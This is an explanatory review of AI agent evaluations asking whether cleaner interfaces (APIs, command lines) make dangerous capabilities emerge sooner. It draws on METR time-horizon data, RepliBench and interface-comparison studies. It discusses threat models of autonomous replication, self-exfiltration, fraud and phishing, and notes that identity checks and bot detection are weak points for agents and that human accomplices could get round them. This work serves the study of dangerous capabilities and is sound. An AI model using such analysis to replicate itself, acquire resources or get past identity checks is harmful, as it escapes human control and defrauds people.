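# How interface structure shapes which dangerous AI agent capabilities emerge first

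## What is the claim about interfaces and dangerous capabilities?

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly observes something, chooses an action and sees the result. Agents write software, search the web, buy goods and manage computers. Since 2023 researchers have also tested whether agents can do dangerous things, such as breaking into networks or renting servers to run copies of themselves. Agents have often succeeded earliest at steps that use documented, predictable digital systems, and later at steps that are vague, that someone resists or that require physical action. The claim about interfaces is that the form of the systems an agent acts on helps to produce this pattern, and so helps to determine which dangerous capabilities appear first.

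A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. An agent that fails at a task on a website may therefore have a weak model, or a good model with a poor browsing tool.

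*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes one pass through the loop. The model writes an action, sometimes after writing out its reasoning, and the harness carries it out, for instance by running a command or controlling a browser. The harness then adds the action and its outcome to the text that the model reads at the next step. One agent in the paper had to make sure that a program would restart after a crash. It tried a command, received the reply "command not found", and switched to another method. It also guessed wrongly where the program was stored, but this produced no error message, so the agent never noticed the mistake and carried on with a script that pointed to the wrong place.

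### One server, three interfaces

An agent's interface to a system is the set of observations it can receive from that system and the actions it can take on it. The interface can change a lot while the task stays the same. For example, *How to Create a Droplet*, a guide from the cloud company DigitalOcean, covers three ways to rent a virtual server.

The control panel is a graphical user interface (GUI), a screen that the user operates by pointing, clicking and typing. The customer works down a page, choosing a location, operating system, memory, storage and login method, some with sliders and some with cards, and then presses a button. The page can hide or disable options that conflict with earlier choices, often with a short explanation. A progress bar shows how close the server is to being ready.

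In a command-line interface (CLI), the user types commands at a text prompt. Here one command replaces the whole page, giving the server's name, region, size and operating system, and three other commands list the permitted values. An application programming interface (API) lets programs call a service through defined requests and replies. A program sends one request containing the same values, then checks at intervals until the reply includes the server's network address. Each method creates the same server. Every action in the control panel is also available through the API, according to DigitalOcean's *Droplet Reference*, and the command-line tool works by calling the API.

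A structured interface behaves predictably, can be read by a program, and has documentation that sets out its actions, inputs and error messages. For example, AWS's *RunInstances*, the reference page for launching a server on Amazon's cloud, gives the type of each input, whether it is required, and for many inputs a default value or a list of every valid value. The service also offers a dry run, which launches nothing and returns one of two named replies to show whether the caller has permission. With the documentation and the dry run, an agent has little left to guess before it launches a server.

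Interfaces vary in how structured they are, and a well-made web form can be much more structured than an undocumented API. Using a structured interface can also depend on completing less structured steps first. DigitalOcean's CLI and API, for example, both require the customer to have an account and an access token for it.

### Ambiguous, opposed and physical steps

Ambiguous steps, where it is unclear what to do or whether it has worked, stay difficult however good the documentation is. Kinniment and colleagues gave an agent a simulated phishing task aimed at a volunteer, and simulated the volunteer's replies. The agent researched a different person with the same name, and nothing it read on the web revealed the mistake.

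A step is opposed when someone is trying to stop the agent. In the same test, the agent tried to sign up for web hosting, and a security check deterred it. Banks and payment firms use a stronger barrier, "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which they verify who is opening an account.

A physical step involves moving something in the world, such as a liquid into a test tube or a parcel to a door. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed reasoning about physical space among the tasks that leading systems still did poorly at the start of the year. A physical step also usually needs equipment or a willing person.

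These difficulties can occur together. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2023 personal post by a colleague of Kinniment's, describes getting past bot detection as "messy and potentially challenging". It also proposes a test in which an agent opens an email account and a cloud account. The test deliberately excludes bot detection, so an agent could pass it and still fail at a real sign-up page.

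A step that someone is defending can also have a clean interface. A login page has two boxes, a button and a plain error message, and it stops an intruder because the intruder lacks the password. An agent's failure at such a page is poor evidence that interfaces matter. Much of the evidence on agents mixes the effects of poor interfaces with those of active defense, because the steps that firms leave undocumented are often the ones they are defending.

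### Which capabilities count as dangerous

The five capabilities relevant here depend on interfaces to different degrees. Cyberattack, meaning unauthorised access to computer systems or disruption of them, happens almost entirely through digital systems, though defenders often resist it. Fraud takes money or goods by deception, so its critical step usually involves getting past a person or a check designed to catch liars. Resource acquisition is an agent obtaining money, accounts or computing power. Most of the individual actions are ordinary commerce, but they become dangerous when an agent does them for a criminal or with nobody in charge.

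Help with biological weapons differs from the other dangerous capabilities because a person would do the laboratory work. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it. A model can score very well on written biology questions and still give little uplift if the person's manual skill is the main limit.

Autonomous replication means that an AI system deploys working copies of itself without human help. Researchers disagree about whether it includes exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of its developer's systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) include this step in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Kinniment and colleagues left it out because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or theft. Exfiltration is also unnecessary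 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers guard heavily against exfiltration, so the same agent can be far from replication under the first definition and close to it under the second.

### Where the claim comes from

Kinniment and colleagues introduced the replication threat model in 2023, while working on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became the independent evaluator METR. They used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to describe a system that can, by itself, make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. They worried that it would be hard to put an upper limit on the harm from a system able to multiply outside human control, since it might run for years in thousands or millions of copies.

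The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest were a phishing task and one that required the agent to download a language model and retrain it to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers, so for most tasks the researchers supplied the credentials in advance. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then developed their own variants of the threat model. OpenAI placed its version under "model autonomy", with four risk levels.

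The idea that easier interfaces could make agents dangerous sooner starts with Kinniment and colleagues, who listed ways in which more dangerous agents could arise from the same underlying model. One was that people might build tools or plugins that make it easier for language models to navigate the world and use its services. They did not argue that interfaces determine the order in which capabilities emerge.

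The researchers' results are weak evidence for this claim. Their agents browsed through a text-based tool adapted from an open-source project, and the researchers were confident that it could be much better, so some of the agents' trouble with websites came from the tool. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* also offers another explanation for why agents might do well at technical steps. It predicts that coding will be a relative strength because models learn from a great deal of code. Models have also read the most about documented interfaces, so it is hard to tell whether familiarity or structure helps agents use them.

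The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the sharper version of the claim in 2025. Its *RepliBench* paper, which tested the component skills of replication, reported that models "excel at tasks involving well-defined interfaces", such as navigating cloud providers' websites, renting servers of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. The same models failed completely at a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check.

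AISI's first example is a website, so "well-defined" covers much more than APIs. The remark also compares tasks, renting a server and satisfying an identity check, that differ in their interface, in whether anyone is resisting the agent, and in the skills they require. The pattern is therefore consistent with the claim but is not a test of it, and the models are now well behind the frontier.

### Three predictions

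The claim becomes testable when it is split into three predictions, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. The same agent does better on the same task when the interface is cleaner.
2. Within a dangerous chain of steps, agents master the structured steps first.
3. Making an interface cleaner brings a dangerous capability forward in time.

A fair test of whether a cleaner interface improves performance keeps the model, task and budget fixed and changes only the interface. If agents did equally well through a screen and through an API, across several models, the prediction would be wrong. If the gap existed in older models but closed in newer ones, the prediction would have been true only of the older models. Both versions of a task should give the agent the same facts, which is difficult because cleaner interfaces tend to carry extra information. For example, Kinniment and colleagues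 noticed GPT-4 trying to use a summarising tool on web addresses, which the tool could not handle, and added a sentence to the instructions ruling this out. That sentence made the interface cleaner but also gave the agent a hint.

The prediction about order would fail if agents regularly got past identity checks, or talked people out of money, before they could carry out the documented steps of the same chain. It would also fail if the order disappeared once researchers compared steps of similar length and technical depth. That comparison is needed because well-documented tasks can still be hard engineering. Among the 2023 tasks, retraining a language model on rented hardware uses documented tools throughout, yet the researchers ranked it alongside phishing as one of the two tasks closest in difficulty to replication itself.

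The choice of score can also distort the order in which capabilities seem to emerge. AISI reports pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time scores about 52% at pass@10 (1 − 0.93^10). That measure is reasonable for a cloud API, where a rejected request has little consequence. But a bank that sees a forged document may not allow nine more tries, so pass@10 can make opposed steps look mastered well before an agent could complete them reliably.

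Whether cleaner interfaces make dangerous capabilities emerge sooner is the hardest of the three questions to test and the most important for policy. It applies directly to agent protocols, which are shared standards that let agents find and use tools, other agents, identity services or payments. DigitalOcean already offers a service of this kind, which lets users create and manage servers with plain-language prompts.

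This prediction could fail even if the other two are right. Suppose an agent must complete four independent steps, with success rates of 60% for renting a server, 90% for each of two technical steps and 50% for an identity check. It completes all four about 24% of the time. A cleaner rental interface that lifts the first rate to 95% raises the overall rate to about 38%. But while the agent can't pass the identity check, the overall rate is zero with either interface. This assumes that there is no way around the check, which may be wrong. AISI thought that models would face significant barriers to ordinary financial services "without human enablers", and a human accomplice is one way around the check.

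Two findings would count against the prediction about timing. Agents might gain a capability through the old website about as early as they would have through the new protocol, because models were getting better at using screens anyway. Or a protocol might spread widely while the dangerous chain stayed blocked at a step the protocol didn't affect. Either finding would have to come from real services, where evidence is scarcest. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and judged that none gave strong grounds for generalising from the test to actual deployment. Their two studies on autonomous replication had opposing results.

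## Why do agents do worse on messy tasks, and by how much?

An agent that can rent a server could fail a bank's identity check for several reasons, five of which have a clear mechanism: what the agent can observe, how many actions it must choose from, whether the system reports errors, whether the agent can undo a mistake, and whether a program can check the result. METR has measured part of their combined effect, mostly on software tasks. The effect is fairly large but leaves a lot unexplained.

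### Five causes

An agent may need information that exists only in other people's heads. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. The staff who maintained the code did this in under five minutes, but the agents failed in all 30 attempts. Outside programmers also struggled, taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers across the issues they attempted. The researchers thought the models knew the tools and techniques but lacked the wider context of the code.

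Agents also overlook information they can easily access. In another of the paper's tasks, a file on the agent's own machine explained how to use an API. The agents typically guessed the API's addresses and opened the file only after an error. Good documentation may therefore help little until a failure prompts the agent to read it.

Each additional action available to an agent is another chance to choose wrongly. An API might accept a few dozen named requests, while a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen has about two million places to click. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that the benchmark's creators examined, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The number of possible action sequences also multiplies with each step. Ten steps with three plausible actions each allow 59,049 sequences, and with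 ten plausible actions each, they allow ten billion. Agents need some early sign that a path is wrong, even though they don't search these sequences blindly.

Error messages give that sign, and newer models use them better. Kwa and colleagues sorted the failed runs of two agents, one built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and one on OpenAI's later model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Failures from giving up early or submitting an unchecked answer rose from 8 to 16. The comparison is loose because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but it suggests that the remaining failures come more from errors the system never reports, like the wrongly guessed file location that the 2023 replication agent didn't notice.

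An agent can learn more by trying when it can undo its mistakes. A failed software test takes a few seconds, and the agent can then edit the code and run the test again. But it can't take back a payment to the wrong account, or a message that has made its reader suspicious. A single mistake has lasting consequences like these in very few of METR's tasks, partly because such tasks would make it more expensive to collect human results for comparison.

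Automatic checking helps an agent both during a task and in training beforehand. During the task, the agent can run a test to decide whether to stop or keep going. In two of the hardest tasks for their length in METR's suite, the agent had to work out a hidden function when each query was costly. Before the task, a developer can use any automatic check for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent may therefore handle a documented interface well because its model has practised on many like it, and it can keep that skill even when no check is available.

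### A chain of ten steps

If an agent succeeds at each of ten independent steps 95% of the time, it completes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If its success rate on one of those steps, perhaps an identity check, is only 5%, the chance of completing all ten drops to about 3%. How much this weak step matters depends on how many times the agent can try it.

| Rule for the weak step | Chance of passing that step | Chance of completing all ten |
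|---|---|---|
| One try | 5% | 3% |
| Three tries, then a lockout | 14% | 9% |
| Fifty free tries | 92% | 58% |
| Unlimited tries, but the agent notices only half of its failures | 10% | 6% |

If an agent has a 5% chance of completing a step on each try and can try fifty times without penalty, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and the weak step almost stops mattering. If the system locks the agent out after three tries, that chance is only 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, even though the agent is equally skilled.

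The last row of the table shows why error messages matter. If the agent notices half of its failures and otherwise carries on as though the step had worked, each try has a 5% chance of success and a 47.5% chance of a failure that it notices and can retry. Even with unlimited tries, it passes only 0.05 / (1 − 0.475) of the time, or about 10%, which is less often than it would with three tries and a clear error message.

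These calculations assume that each try is independent, which is often wrong. An agent that fails because it lacks a document will still lack it on the fiftieth try. A 5% average success rate can also come from an agent that always passes at one site in twenty and never at the others, and that agent gains nothing by retrying at the same site. However, an agent that learns from each error message could do better than 92%.

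Some real tasks resemble such a chain more than others. METR found that models' success on some sets of coding problems fell steeply as the problems took humans longer to solve, but that the length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it. METR's researchers suspect that answering a question about a long video takes about as many steps as answering one about a short video, so the extra length adds few chances to fail.

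### Time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, had skilled people attempt most of them, and set each task's length from the times of the successful attempts. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and then fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

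Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR puts the average β on these tasks at roughly 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks about a fifth as long as its horizon, or around 24 minutes.

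In the original paper, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length now doubles every 3.6 months.

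Nearly all of the 170 original tasks gave the agent a structured interface. An agent could solve all 97 tasks in the largest group by editing text from a command line. None of the 170 required using a mouse or working with or against people or other agents. The trend measured on these tasks therefore mostly shows what agents can do with text-based systems that respond predictably. It gives little direct evidence about how agents would handle websites, bank staff or defended networks.

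### What the messiness score measures

Kwa and colleagues knew that real work has features that their tasks mostly lacked. They listed 16 of these features and had two contractors and a researcher mark which ones were present in each of the longer tasks. A task's messiness is the number of features it has, from 0 to 16. The features overlap only partly with the five causes:

| What the features concern | METR's messiness factors |
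|---|---|
| What the agent can observe | It must seek out information; it can't easily tell whether it caused an effect; part of the scoring is hidden |
| Whether it can undo a mistake | Irreversible mistakes are likely; the starting state is hard to restore; a limited resource can run out |
| Whether a program can check the result | Scoring isn't fully automatic; the agent has no ready-made check during the task; the result must serve a purpose beyond the stated conditions |
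| Opponents and timing | Something exploits the agent's weaknesses; the environment changes by itself; the task needs real-time coordination |
| Other | The task comes from real life; the situation is novel; the agent must modify itself; the agent must improve itself |

The messiness score is a poor measure of interface structure because none of its factors measures how many actions the agent must choose among, or whether it works through a screen or an API. A task at a fully documented command line can score very high, and filling in a clumsy web form might score close to zero.

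The average task scored 3.2 out of 16. On the tasks from the largest group, agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the task alone would predict, with a slope of −0.081 and an R-squared of 0.251. The quantity that the researchers plotted is the observed success rate minus the predicted one, so each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. (Elsewhere in the paper they divide the same difference by the predicted rate. On that reading, the drop would be 8.1% of the predicted rate, which is smaller.)

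By this estimate, an agent would succeed about 39 percentage points less often on a task that scores 8 than on an average task of the same length. If length alone predicted a 70% success rate, it might succeed around 31% of the time. But messiness accounts for only about a quarter of the variation that task length leaves unexplained (R-squared of 0.251), so two equally long and equally messy tasks can still differ a lot in difficulty.

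No task scored above 8, so we can't safely extend the estimate to messier tasks. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the straight line to 15 would take nearly 100 percentage points off the success rate of an average task, which is impossible for most tasks. Many of the most worrying real-world steps, such as deceiving someone who is on guard against fraud, would probably also score high.

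The slope may also overstate the effect, because the researchers chose features that they expected to make tasks harder and that seemed relevant to the failures of the models they had. They warned that this selects against those models in particular, and that adjustments based on the score would probably work less well for much later models. Models from late 2026 are well outside the range the paper tested.

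Messiness lowered agents' success rates but didn't slow their improvement. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks. If this holds more widely, agents will become capable of messy tasks too, but later than clean ones. This comparison covers only clean and moderately messy tasks, though, and it is quite possible that progress is slower on tasks with a messiness score of 12.

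One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what an agent will find messy. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version of a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of research files. It had random numbers for folder names, meaningless file names and instructions that no longer named the report containing the answer. People took 53 minutes on the messy version and 24 on the tidy one, but the agent built on o1 succeeded more often on the messy version, 50% of the time instead of 34%. The tidy version's instructions mentioned the "AR report", and the agent often searched for exactly that phrase, failed to find it because the file was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more broadly. A cleaner interface can hurt an agent if the extra information is slightly wrong.

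### Differences between kinds of work

If the type of interface matters, agents should have shorter horizons on work they do through a screen. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons for nine benchmarks. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, science questions and mathematics contests. On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate desktop programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

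Because time horizons grow exponentially, the gap can be converted into calendar time. A factor of 40 is about 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is about 6.6, so with a doubling every four months the gap is about 21 to 27 months. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. If the growth rates stayed the same, agents would by mid-2027 have reached the horizon on computer-use tasks that they had on software tasks in mid-2025.

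These figures are rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume the same value of β as for software, and it had no other benchmark of visual computer use for comparison. Bad clicking also can't fully explain the short horizons, because agents had short horizons on WebArena too, where they can read pages as text. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the interface as testing the same task through two interfaces can.

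Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, so messy domains may not all trail software by a constant two years.

### How far to trust the numbers in 2026

METR's time horizon estimates are imprecise. In January 2026, one of the main METR researchers behind the original paper pointed out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. People also can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more.

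That same month METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. But by March, METR reported that the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure, and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set but about 7 hours on the tasks that METR had kept private. A few research engineering tasks accounted for most of the difference.

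The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring about the order in which capabilities emerge, because a constant error would move the dates for every software task together.

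A task suite that leaves out messy work is a bigger worry than a constant error. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, according to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reported that in another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Eleven days earlier, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

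### Messy work that people pay for

The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to current messy work than a score devised in 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

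The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is evidence against the idea that agents improve only on tasks a program can score. Even at 41.3%, agents still fail most projects, and the gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models shows how much the success rate depends on the model. The index doesn't include a matching set of clean projects, so it can't show how much of the remaining failure comes from messiness.

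*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the same month, reports weaker results. None of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Both findings can be true, since a model can match a freelancer on two projects in five and still fall below what an employer wants from someone doing the job every day.

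Freelance projects are also only moderately messy compared with tasks that involve dangerous capabilities. The client supplies a brief and wants the work to succeed, and nobody is trying to catch the agent the way a fraud investigator or network defender would.

### Rival explanations

Agents might do well at structured tasks for reasons that have little to do with structure. Models may have seen more text about the systems involved. Training is easier because programs can check the results, and developers spend more on these tasks because customers pay for them. Benchmarks may also contain too many clean tasks, which would make the pattern look clearer than it is.

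In June 2026 a researcher used METR's data to try to distinguish between some of these. GPT-5.4 examined each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the agent could easily check its score, whether it could recover from mistakes and whether the task resembled common training material. The researcher then compared these grades with how much better or worse four recent models did than task length predicted. The three most promising properties had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one expected. In a wider set, only one property was statistically significant, barely and on just one of three metrics. That property was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

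This result is weak evidence against every simple explanation, including the one based on interfaces. The researcher still believed that agents' strengths were uneven and mostly blamed the method and the data for the result. All of the tasks were software tasks that a program could grade, so properties such as automatic scoring varied little, which made their effects hard to detect. The result does count against the idea that a short checklist could predict which software tasks agents will find hard.

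Programs can easily score nearly all computer-use benchmarks, yet models' horizons on them were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software in 2025. Ease of checking alone therefore can't explain the gap. Seeing and operating a screen, or how much models had practised it, must matter too. A simple interface also isn't enough when nobody can easily say what a right answer is. To score philosophical arguments, a model only has to read text and write a number, but models still fell short of people.

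Familiarity with an interface from training data is a strong rival explanation because it fits both cases. The API example supports it, since agents guessed at addresses as though they already knew the system before they read the file that described it. The cleanest test would compare how agents do on a well-documented interface that no model has seen and a badly designed one that is common online. If agents did better on the badly designed one, familiarity would be the main explanation.

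*How to game the METR plot* makes the case for commercial investment as an explanation. At the time, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models, and most of them were cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. OpenAI had openly targeted these skills in its coding models, and any developer could hire firms to produce more training tasks of the same kind. The post argues that METR was measuring skills developers were already paying to improve, but it doesn't accuse them of training to improve their place on the plot.

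If investment drives the order in which dangerous capabilities emerge, then models became good at cyberattack early partly because developers chose to train them on security problems, and developers could bring another capability forward by investing in it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks, but the objection is about training on similar tasks.

The way benchmark designers select tasks probably contributes to the pattern too. Designers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, as METR acknowledges, and they need tasks that are easy to score. Both criteria favour areas where progress is about to happen, which can explain why measured progress looks so smooth and fast. But they don't explain why agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's own suite, because every task in it went through the same selection.

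The explanations also reinforce one another. A system with documented actions and clear replies is easy to copy as a training exercise and easy to check, so developers can improve models on it cheaply, and the resulting products give them a reason to do more. Some apparent effects of training or investment may therefore originate in the interface. This is the most plausible account on present evidence, although nobody has measured how much each step contributes.

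How soon a new agent protocol would make agents more capable depends on why clean interfaces help them. If clean interfaces help directly, by giving agents better observations and clearer errors, existing models would improve as soon as they connect to the protocol. If they help mainly through training, most of the gain would come with the next generation of models.

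## Does the same agent do better when only the interface changes?

In 2024, agents did much better through APIs than through websites. By late 2026, good models succeed about as often through a screen as through an API if both offer the same actions, though the screen is still usually slower. A clean interface that lacks some necessary actions can be worse than a clumsy one that has them all.

### Websites and APIs in 2024

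*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built on GPT-4o on WebArena, whose tasks take place on working copies of several kinds of website. One agent browsed, reading each page as a text outline of its links, buttons and boxes. Another wrote code that called the sites' APIs. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks and the API agent 29.2%. An agent that could switch between the two methods completed 38.9%.

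In one task, the agent had to count the changes a particular user had made to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list and scrolled through other people's changes until it had used its 15 steps, then answered that the user had made none. The API agent downloaded the list and counted the user's entries with three lines of code. Some of this advantage came from writing code, which the browsing agent couldn't do, so the experiment changed more than the interface.

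The API agent's advantage also varied a lot between sites:

| Site | Kinds of API request | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

The API agent gained most on the code-hosting site and the map, which had the best APIs. The forum's API originally offered only 18 kinds of request, with no way to vote on a post. When the researchers added 13 more, the API agent's success rate on the forum doubled from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a random sample of 100 tasks, the API agent failed 67, and in 50 of those failures the API had no way to do the task.

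In 2024, redesigning the commands and feedback of the coding agent SWE-agent also raised its success rate, even though the model stayed the same.

### A clean interface with missing actions

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compares screen agents and command-line agents under more closely matched conditions. Its test has 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including a spreadsheet, an audio editor and a web browser. Both kinds of agent had identical goals, starting files and automatic checks of the final result. The screen agents could look at screenshots, click, drag, type and scroll. The command-line agents had a library of ready-made commands, called skills, for each application. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the library by editing files directly, because that would have tested their programming ability instead of the interface.

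The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, using the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. For the three models that the researchers tested both ways, the gap was wider:

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command line | Average time by screen | Average time by command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
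| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

The same model did 24 to 35 percentage points worse through the command line. If structured interfaces always helped, we would expect it to do better.

Gaps in the command library explain much of this result. The researchers found that its commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that the tasks had to pass. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the library until it covered every check. With the repaired library, the GPT-5.5 agent passed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%. This is an upper bound on what better commands might achieve, because the repairs drew on the checks. A developer writing commands for tasks that nobody has specified yet wouldn't know which commands were missing.

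Coverage is the share of a task's necessary actions that an interface offers. Documentation and error messages help an agent choose among the available actions, but they can't help if the right action is missing. Graphical applications tend to have good coverage because their makers expect people to do everything through the screen.

In one task, agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. Every screen agent did this through the audio editor's menus, but every command-line agent failed because the commands didn't reliably create labels. Another task required a four-page diagram. The library had commands for pages, shapes and connecting lines, so every command-line agent succeeded. The screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

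Coverage matters for dangerous capabilities too. A cloud company's API, for example, may let an agent launch servers but not open the account it needs first. To judge whether a new API or protocol makes a chain of steps possible, we need to know which steps it covers and how clearly it documents them.

Even with better coverage, the agent with the repaired library still failed 31% of the tasks. Its success rate fell from 47.2% to 41.7% on spreadsheet tasks and stayed at 35.3% on web tasks. GPT-5.4, working through the screen, passed 61.1% of the same spreadsheet tasks and 88.2% of the same web tasks.

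Zhou and colleagues also tested whether screen agents failed because they didn't know the procedure. The researchers added step-by-step directions, with menu paths and exact names, to 176 tasks. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. This suggests that better documentation would do little to raise screen agents' success rates, because their main difficulty is carrying out long sequences of actions without a mistake.

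Agents with an unrestricted command line depend less on coverage, because they can write missing commands themselves. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports results for coding agents with this access on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% from the command line, or 71.8% after an audit of the results, compared with 78.7% through the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%, or 68.5% after the audit, compared with 78.0% through the screen. The audit raised both command-line scores by about 18 points, more than the remaining gaps between the two interfaces. Scoring can affect results as much as the interface does when a benchmark's tasks and checks were designed for one interface.

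### The same actions through both interfaces

If two interfaces offer the same actions, coverage can't explain a difference in how well an agent performs with them. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran such a comparison in November for *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, using four programs they had built for robotics-style competitions. An agent based on Google's Gemini Flash models used each program through either a screen or a text API, with the same model, task inputs and underlying operations in both cases.

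| Task | API score | Screen score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Selecting a part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The agent did better with the screen on two tasks and worse on two, never by more than four points. This is the best evidence that a structured interface no longer raises success rates much when both interfaces have equal coverage.

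The researchers designed the screens themselves, for software they wanted an agent to use, so the result may not hold for ordinary websites, which may be much worse. They used only a subset of each competition's tasks and one family of models, and gave no margins of error for the comparison. The tasks also depend heavily on recognising places and objects in images. If recognition is the hard part, the two scores will be close however good or bad the buttons are. A similar test on account settings, payment forms or cloud control panels would tell us more about dangerous capabilities.

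Aggarwal and Welleck cite two other results in support. They had earlier found that the gap between screen-only agents and agents with API help narrowed over successive generations of Claude. They also say that the strongest agents on ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, did at least as well through screens as through APIs. They give no scores, task descriptions or model names for the ApprenticeBench result, so it adds little weight to their own measurements.

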